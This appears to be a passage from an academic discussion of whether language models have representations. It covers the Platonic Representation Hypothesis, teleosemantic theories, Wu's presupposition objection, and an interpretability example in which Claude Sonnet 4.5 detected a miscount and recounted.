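Researchers have also found that different models organise their activations more similarly as they grow. Some infer that the models are converging on the structure of reality, an idea known as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reply that two models can match without our knowing what either represents. They also cite work from 2026 showing that larger models offer more chances for spurious matches, and that many of the reported similarities disappeared once researchers corrected for this. They recommend studying what activations do in particular tasks, and favour theories like Shea's.

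*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) separates the question of whether a model's states connect to things outside it from the question of how those states relate to one another. Similarity between models bears mainly on the second question. Baker and colleagues are more permissive about the word "representation". They think that calling any informative state a representation suits some research, and that stricter definitions suit other research but are no more correct.

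In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) doubts that any of the main theories can determine whether language models have representations in a demanding sense. In this sense, a representation must be about something, the system must use it in a way that depends on what it is about, and the system's own organisation must register when the representation is wrong. Wu argues that teleosemantics and its rivals explain what a state represents only by assuming a system that already represents things. This objection seems too strong when applied to the proposal about training, because researchers can identify which layers use a vector, and how it lowered the loss, without assuming that it represents anything.

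The requirement that a system register its own errors is harder to meet. Sofroniew and colleagues give an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5's training in which the model counted 21 customers in a document that gave the total as 20. The "panicked" vector became active, and the model recounted. So the model can register an inconsistency and act on it. But this inconsistency was between its count and a line of text, and the model would have detected nothing if the document had been consistently wrong about the customers.
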